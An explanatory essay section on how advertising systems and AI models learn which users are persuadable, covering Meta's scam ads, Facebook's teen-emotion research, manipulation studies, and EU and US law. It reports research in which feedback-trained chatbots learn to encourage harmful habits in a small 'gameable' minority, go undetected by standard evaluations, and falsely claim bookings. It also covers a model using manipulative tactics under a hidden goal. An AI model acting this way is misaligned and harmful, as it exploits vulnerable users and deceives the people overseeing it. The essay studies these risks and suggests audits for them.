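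The raw conversations should stay private too. Accepting the assistant's terms of service doesn't mean a user has agreed to let strangers read about a death in the family. An independent reviewer could relabel a sample on the company's computers and publish only the error rate. If users later give specific consent, the company could share their conversations with researchers after removing details about other people.

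Nobody outside the company should get the individual scores, except that users should be able to see their own and have it deleted on request. Checking the finding doesn't require the scores, and the company can warn people on the list directly if necessary. If a fraudster had already obtained the list, the company would need to warn everyone on it immediately and might have to give their names to their banks, but it would still have no reason to publish the names.

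## Controlling findings that companies and models keep to themselves

Journals and ethics boards can control a finding only if someone has stated it and wants to publish it. The company with the bereaved shoppers could keep its finding secret and use it to sell more to grieving people without involving either. It could also do this without having a finding. An assistant trained to sell as much as possible could learn to push harder with grieving users even if nobody had asked which users were persuadable. In both cases, controls have to apply to how companies and their AI systems treat people.

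### Advertising systems that learn who responds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chooses in stages which advertisements to show each user. A system called Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of advertisements down to a few thousand. Larger models then predict how valuable each one would be to the user and the advertiser, and pick the ones to show. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit by Santa Clara County in California, quotes Meta's descriptions of these systems, which learn from people's past clicks. Advertisers used to specify an audience, such as women in New York between 24 and 35, but Meta's software can now recommend one. The software stores what it has learned as numbers inside a model, so it can act on a pattern such as "lonely people respond to investment offers" without anyone writing it down.

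Predicting who will buy isn't usually the same as finding out who is persuadable, but fraud is an exception. Almost nobody sends money to a fake investment scheme they have never heard of, so $Y(0)$ is close to zero and

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x] \approx E[Y(1) \mid X = x].$$

A model that accurately predicts who will pay a fraudster identifies the people that fraudster can persuade. Clicks are a weaker guide because many people who click never pay.

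In November 2025, Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. According to the documents, users who click on these advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to people's interests. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article.

Meta estimated in late 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. It also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods.

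Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices. If the software's estimates are accurate and it rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters, about 900 of them are, and all 1,000 can keep advertising if they pay more. Higher prices drive some fraudsters away, but they also give the rest more reason to target only likely victims.

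Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that the higher prices had reduced both scam reports and, slightly, advertising revenue. Stone did not dispute that the documents are genuine, only what they mean, and he did not address the statement that people who click on scam advertisements see more of them.

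Horwitz then tested Meta's systems by placing advertisements that promised a return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 users saw them. Meta's AI tools offered ten new versions, one of which read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" If Horwitz had accepted the versions, Meta would have tested them and moved money to the ones that did best, and nobody at Meta would have needed to decide to aim the scheme at people who were short of money.

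Santa Clara County alleges that Meta directs scam advertisements to "the users most likely to be taken in by those ads". The county's evidence, which is the Reuters article and Meta's descriptions of its software, makes the allegation plausible but doesn't show how much more often these users see scams or how much more money they lose. Meta could find out by turning off personalisation of suspicious advertisements for a random half of its users and comparing how many people in each half report losses.

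### Facebook's research on teenagers

A company can also deliberately study its users' weak moments and share the results only with its customers. In 2017, *The Australian* obtained a confidential 23-page Facebook document about young people's emotions. IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* reports that Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "overwhelmed", and when they needed "a confidence boost". According to Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017), the analysis used data from over six million young people.

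Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the premise of the newspaper's story misleading and denied that the company offered tools to target people by their emotional state. Facebook said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that nobody had used it to target advertisements, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. But it acknowledged that the research had not gone through its normal review process, and it didn't deny sharing the research with an advertiser.

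Aggregated data protect individuals' privacy but can still help someone exploit them. If teenagers feel worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser can use this without knowing who any of them are. However, the reports describe what Facebook knew about how teenagers felt, not whether advertisements affected them more when they felt worst, which an advertiser might have assumed.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA, Public Interest Groups Call on Facebook to Release Information* (2017) describes a letter asking Facebook to publish the whole document. The dispute resurfaced when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee, testified about the targeting of teenagers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* reports that Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality" and repeated its 2017 denial. The public evidence supports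 the conclusion that Facebook studied when teenagers felt insecure, but it doesn't settle whether anyone used that research to choose who saw an advertisement.

### Knowledge in a model's weights

An LLM's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it replies, can contain knowledge about users that the model's developer has never seen. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models to win approval from simulated users.

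In the main experiment on vulnerable users, the chatbot acted as a therapist. An LLM wrote descriptions of thousands of imaginary users, each with a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger, and wrote a message from each user asking for help. The chatbot, a small model with safety training called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to each message. A second copy of the model then played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked "thumbs down", trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process.

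Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get good ratings from them by doing harm. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it encouraged their bad habits. The other users made their own decisions and didn't reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

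The chatbot needs a clue about whom it is talking to because few users are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The reply then improves the average rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With 2% of users gameable, the odds that a user is gameable are 1 to 49 without a clue, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A description that implies someone is gullible can easily be that informative.

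The clue can also be something nobody would think to check. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable, and their descriptions differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

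In another version, gameable users and other users started with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Hiding personal details from an assistant therefore may not prevent it from treating some people worse.

Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as it had before training, probably because they don't include the kind of user it had learned to exploit. Reading real conversations would work better, though reviewers would still have to recognise the harm. If every conversation with the 2% is harmful, a random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance.

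Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having an LLM remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. But in a separate experiment with a booking assistant, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming it had made a booking and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

### From simulated users to real ones

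These experiments show that a model can learn to single out a small group, but not how often this happens with real people. The researchers made the two kinds of simulated user sharply different. Real people are less consistent, and many never rate a reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the set-up were also unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed. The researchers didn't train on feedback from real users because it would have been expensive and raised ethical problems.

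They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. This is a reasonable argument for testing deployed models, but that minority must also be recognisable and give enough feedback for training to pick up the pattern. Being gameable isn't quite the same as being persuadable. The simulated users in the therapy experiment already wanted to gamble or smoke, and the chatbot learned who would reward it for agreeing.

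Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Those people were judging answers to questions, so the stakes were lower than in therapy.

A clearer case of learning from ordinary users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other training against flattery. Its usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The case shows that approval from real users can push a widely used model in a harmful direction without its developer intending it. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o learned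 to target a vulnerable minority, because the flattery was a general problem.

The company with the bereaved shoppers could look for targeting by copying 1,000 messages to its assistant, adding a mention of a recent death to each copy, and comparing the replies with those to the originals. If the assistant recommended more expensive products or urged people to hurry when a message mentioned a death, the company would have found a problem without experimenting on grieving people. This test works only for clues that the company thinks of. To find others, it could search for the most aggressive replies and look at what their recipients had in common.

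An assistant's weights also need protection if they contain this kind of knowledge. If a company released them publicly, it would give others a way to recognise vulnerable users, even if neither the company nor a reviewer could find that knowledge in the weights.

### European laws on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To fall under the ban, a system must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if a system meets all the conditions. One of its examples concerns an AI toy that interacts with children.

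The next table applies the ban to the company's recommendations and to a more harmful use of the same finding.

| Condition | Ordinary products recommended to bereaved users | Expensive loans recommended to bereaved users in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a vulnerability | Possibly, if grief lowers their resistance | Yes, if the assistant plays on their grief or debt |
| Due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Probably not | Probably, because of the debt |
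| Materially distorts behaviour | Unclear, since the products may be useful | Probably, if they wouldn't otherwise have borrowed |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Likely, if they can't repay |

The second condition makes it hard to protect the bereaved. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counted some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, as a "social or economic situation", but not loneliness, which anyone can experience. Anyone can experience grief too. Another part of the same article bans harmful manipulation and deception whatever the victim's situation, but it also requires significant harm.

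The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree about when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules start to apply on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says authorities could enforce the ban from August 2025. They probably differ because the Act's rules on fines took effect a year before most of the authorities' other powers.

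Member states told the Commission they lacked the practical experience and concrete cases to judge the bans. Any case since August 2026 would still be at an early stage, so nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "significant harm".

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Meta documents, the company expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, far less than the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from the ones with the greatest legal risk. A fine of 7% of its 2024 revenue would have been about $11 billion. But if the chance of that fine were one in ten, the expected cost would be only $1.1 billion, so a large maximum fine does little unless regulators can find out what a company's systems are doing.

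An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, applies better to the case of the bereaved shoppers. When deciding whether a trader used undue influence, a court considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A death in the family could clearly be such a misfortune. A single polite recommendation would probably not count as undue influence, but repeated pressure might.

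However, the trader has to be aware of the misfortune. A company that labels users as bereaved and has measured how they respond meets this condition. If an assistant has learned on its own to recognise grief, its owner might be able to argue that nobody knew, which gives companies a reason not to check what their assistants have learned. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because it covers a system's effects as well as its aims. Holla's *The AI Act explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that a company may face enforcement even for using prohibited AI unknowingly.

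### Rules on political targeting and on minors

Under EU rules on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, an advertiser may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided it and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The rules also ban profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. A party that wanted to contact bereaved people about inheritance tax therefore couldn't just buy the company's list. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU rather than apply the rules. The rules don't apply to shopping recommendations.

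Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has banned all but the smallest online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. So a social network couldn't use a 15-year-old's grief to choose advertisements for them. But the ban wouldn't clearly stop an advertiser from showing everyone the same advertisement on an evening when teenagers tend to feel low, which is one way to use research like Facebook's.

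For adults, the Act bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the groups they had joined, after the Commission asked whether this could reveal such data. Bereavement is not itself a sensitive category, though a message about treatment for depression would reveal health data. The Act might not apply to the company's assistant, since a shop that sells only its own products may not count as an online platform.

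### Consumer protection in the United States

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The law doesn't require victims to belong to a listed group, so it can cover practices that exploit people's grief.

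Showing that the company had injured the bereaved would be harder. The 5-point gap between them and everyone else amounts to about 100 extra purchases a month among 2,000 users. If each costs $30, the total is $3,000 a month, including some spending on things people needed. The Federal Trade Commission would probably have a stronger case if the assistant sold loans, or if the company had promised to choose recommendations only in the user's interest. Breaking that promise could be deceptive even if each purchase was small.

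Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, but states have similar laws, and several governments have used theirs against Meta:

- In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands accused the company of deliberately profiting from scam advertisements, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025) reports.
- Santa Clara County sued in May 2026 under California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition.
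- Rhode Island followed in October, the first US state to do so. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, it wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor.

All three lawsuits draw on the Reuters articles. Without the leaked documents, the plaintiffs would have had far less evidence of what Meta knew. Regulators who want to control unpublished findings can't rely on leaks, so they need the power to inspect companies' systems and experiments.

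Private plaintiffs have sued too. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that people who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams then saw advertisements for fake services that offered to recover it. Having paid one fraudster would be a very informative sign of susceptibility, but the plaintiffs' account is only an allegation, and the report comes from a website that lists legal claims.

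Meta's defences could limit how far these cases go. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's argument that its terms of service never promised to keep all misleading content from users, which it says would be impossible. Meta also relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America, which sued Meta in April, argues that this protection is narrower than Meta claims, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Santa Clara County tries to avoid Section 230 by emphasising that Meta itself chooses who sees the advertisements and helps to write them. The law would probably protect the company with the shopping assistant less, because the assistant's recommendations are the company's own.

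State consumer law can be expensive for a platform. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims about addictive design and harm to young users' mental health, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026). The settlement also requires new safety features for children, but it concerned the design of Meta's products, not the use of findings about who is persuadable.

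A 2021 criminal case comes closer to the sale of such findings. The marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million after employees sold lists of consumers to clients who were defrauding older people. Epsilon had used data on past behaviour to predict who would respond to mailings. The case shows that US law can be used against someone who knowingly gives fraudsters a list of likely victims. Proving what employees knew would be much harder if an automated system had matched the fraudsters with their victims.

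### How AI developers test for manipulation

AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation before release, and Akbulut and colleagues give one of the most detailed accounts of this testing. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information, while the others talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds.

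Half of the people who talked to the model got a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of that version's replies contained at least one such tactic. The figure was still 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive people. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but people changed their minds less in conversations that contained them. This doesn't prove that the appeals backfired, because the model may have used them more with people who were already resisting.

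The model was most effective in finance, where it changed people's beliefs, and their willingness to invest a small bonus, more than the cards did. It was least effective in health. People who already leaned towards the supplement the model favoured were less likely to strengthen their view after talking to the version with only a hidden goal than after reading the cards. Differences between countries mostly involved India, where results differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

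These studies measure harm below the AI Act's threshold, because deliberately causing participants significant harm would be unethical. They also report average results, so they would probably miss a model that manipulated only a small minority. Each study had about 1,120 participants, or about 370 per condition, so if 2% of people were vulnerable, each condition would include about seven of them. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable groups are exploited to future research.

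Developers' policies on manipulation vary. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, has covered harmful manipulation since 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent framework in April 2025 and said it would address the problem through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

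All three policies cover what a model might do to people but not what a developer learns about them. Suppose a developer searched its own conversation logs and found that users who had recently lost a job were unusually easy to persuade. None of the policies would clearly require it to restrict access to the finding, tell a regulator or keep the finding from the team that sells subscriptions. Privacy rules might limit who can read the conversations, but employees can still share a statistical result about a group within the company without reading them.

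A policy for conversation logs could start by limiting who may use such findings and for what. In the bereavement example, safeguard designers could use the finding to turn off recommendations, but the sales team could not use it to choose customers. The company would also have to keep sales and approval ratings from bereaved users out of the assistant's training, or the assistant might still learn to exploit those users. An outside auditor should be able to check both restrictions by examining the training data and the assistant's replies.

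Sales figures alone wouldn't reveal a problem quickly. The monthly estimate of the gap between bereaved users and everyone else has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the month-to-month change has a standard error of about 2.5. If an update doubled the gap from 5 points to 10, comparing the months before and after would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. The company should therefore run its test with added mentions of a death before releasing each update, so that it can fix the assistant before any grieving person uses the new version.
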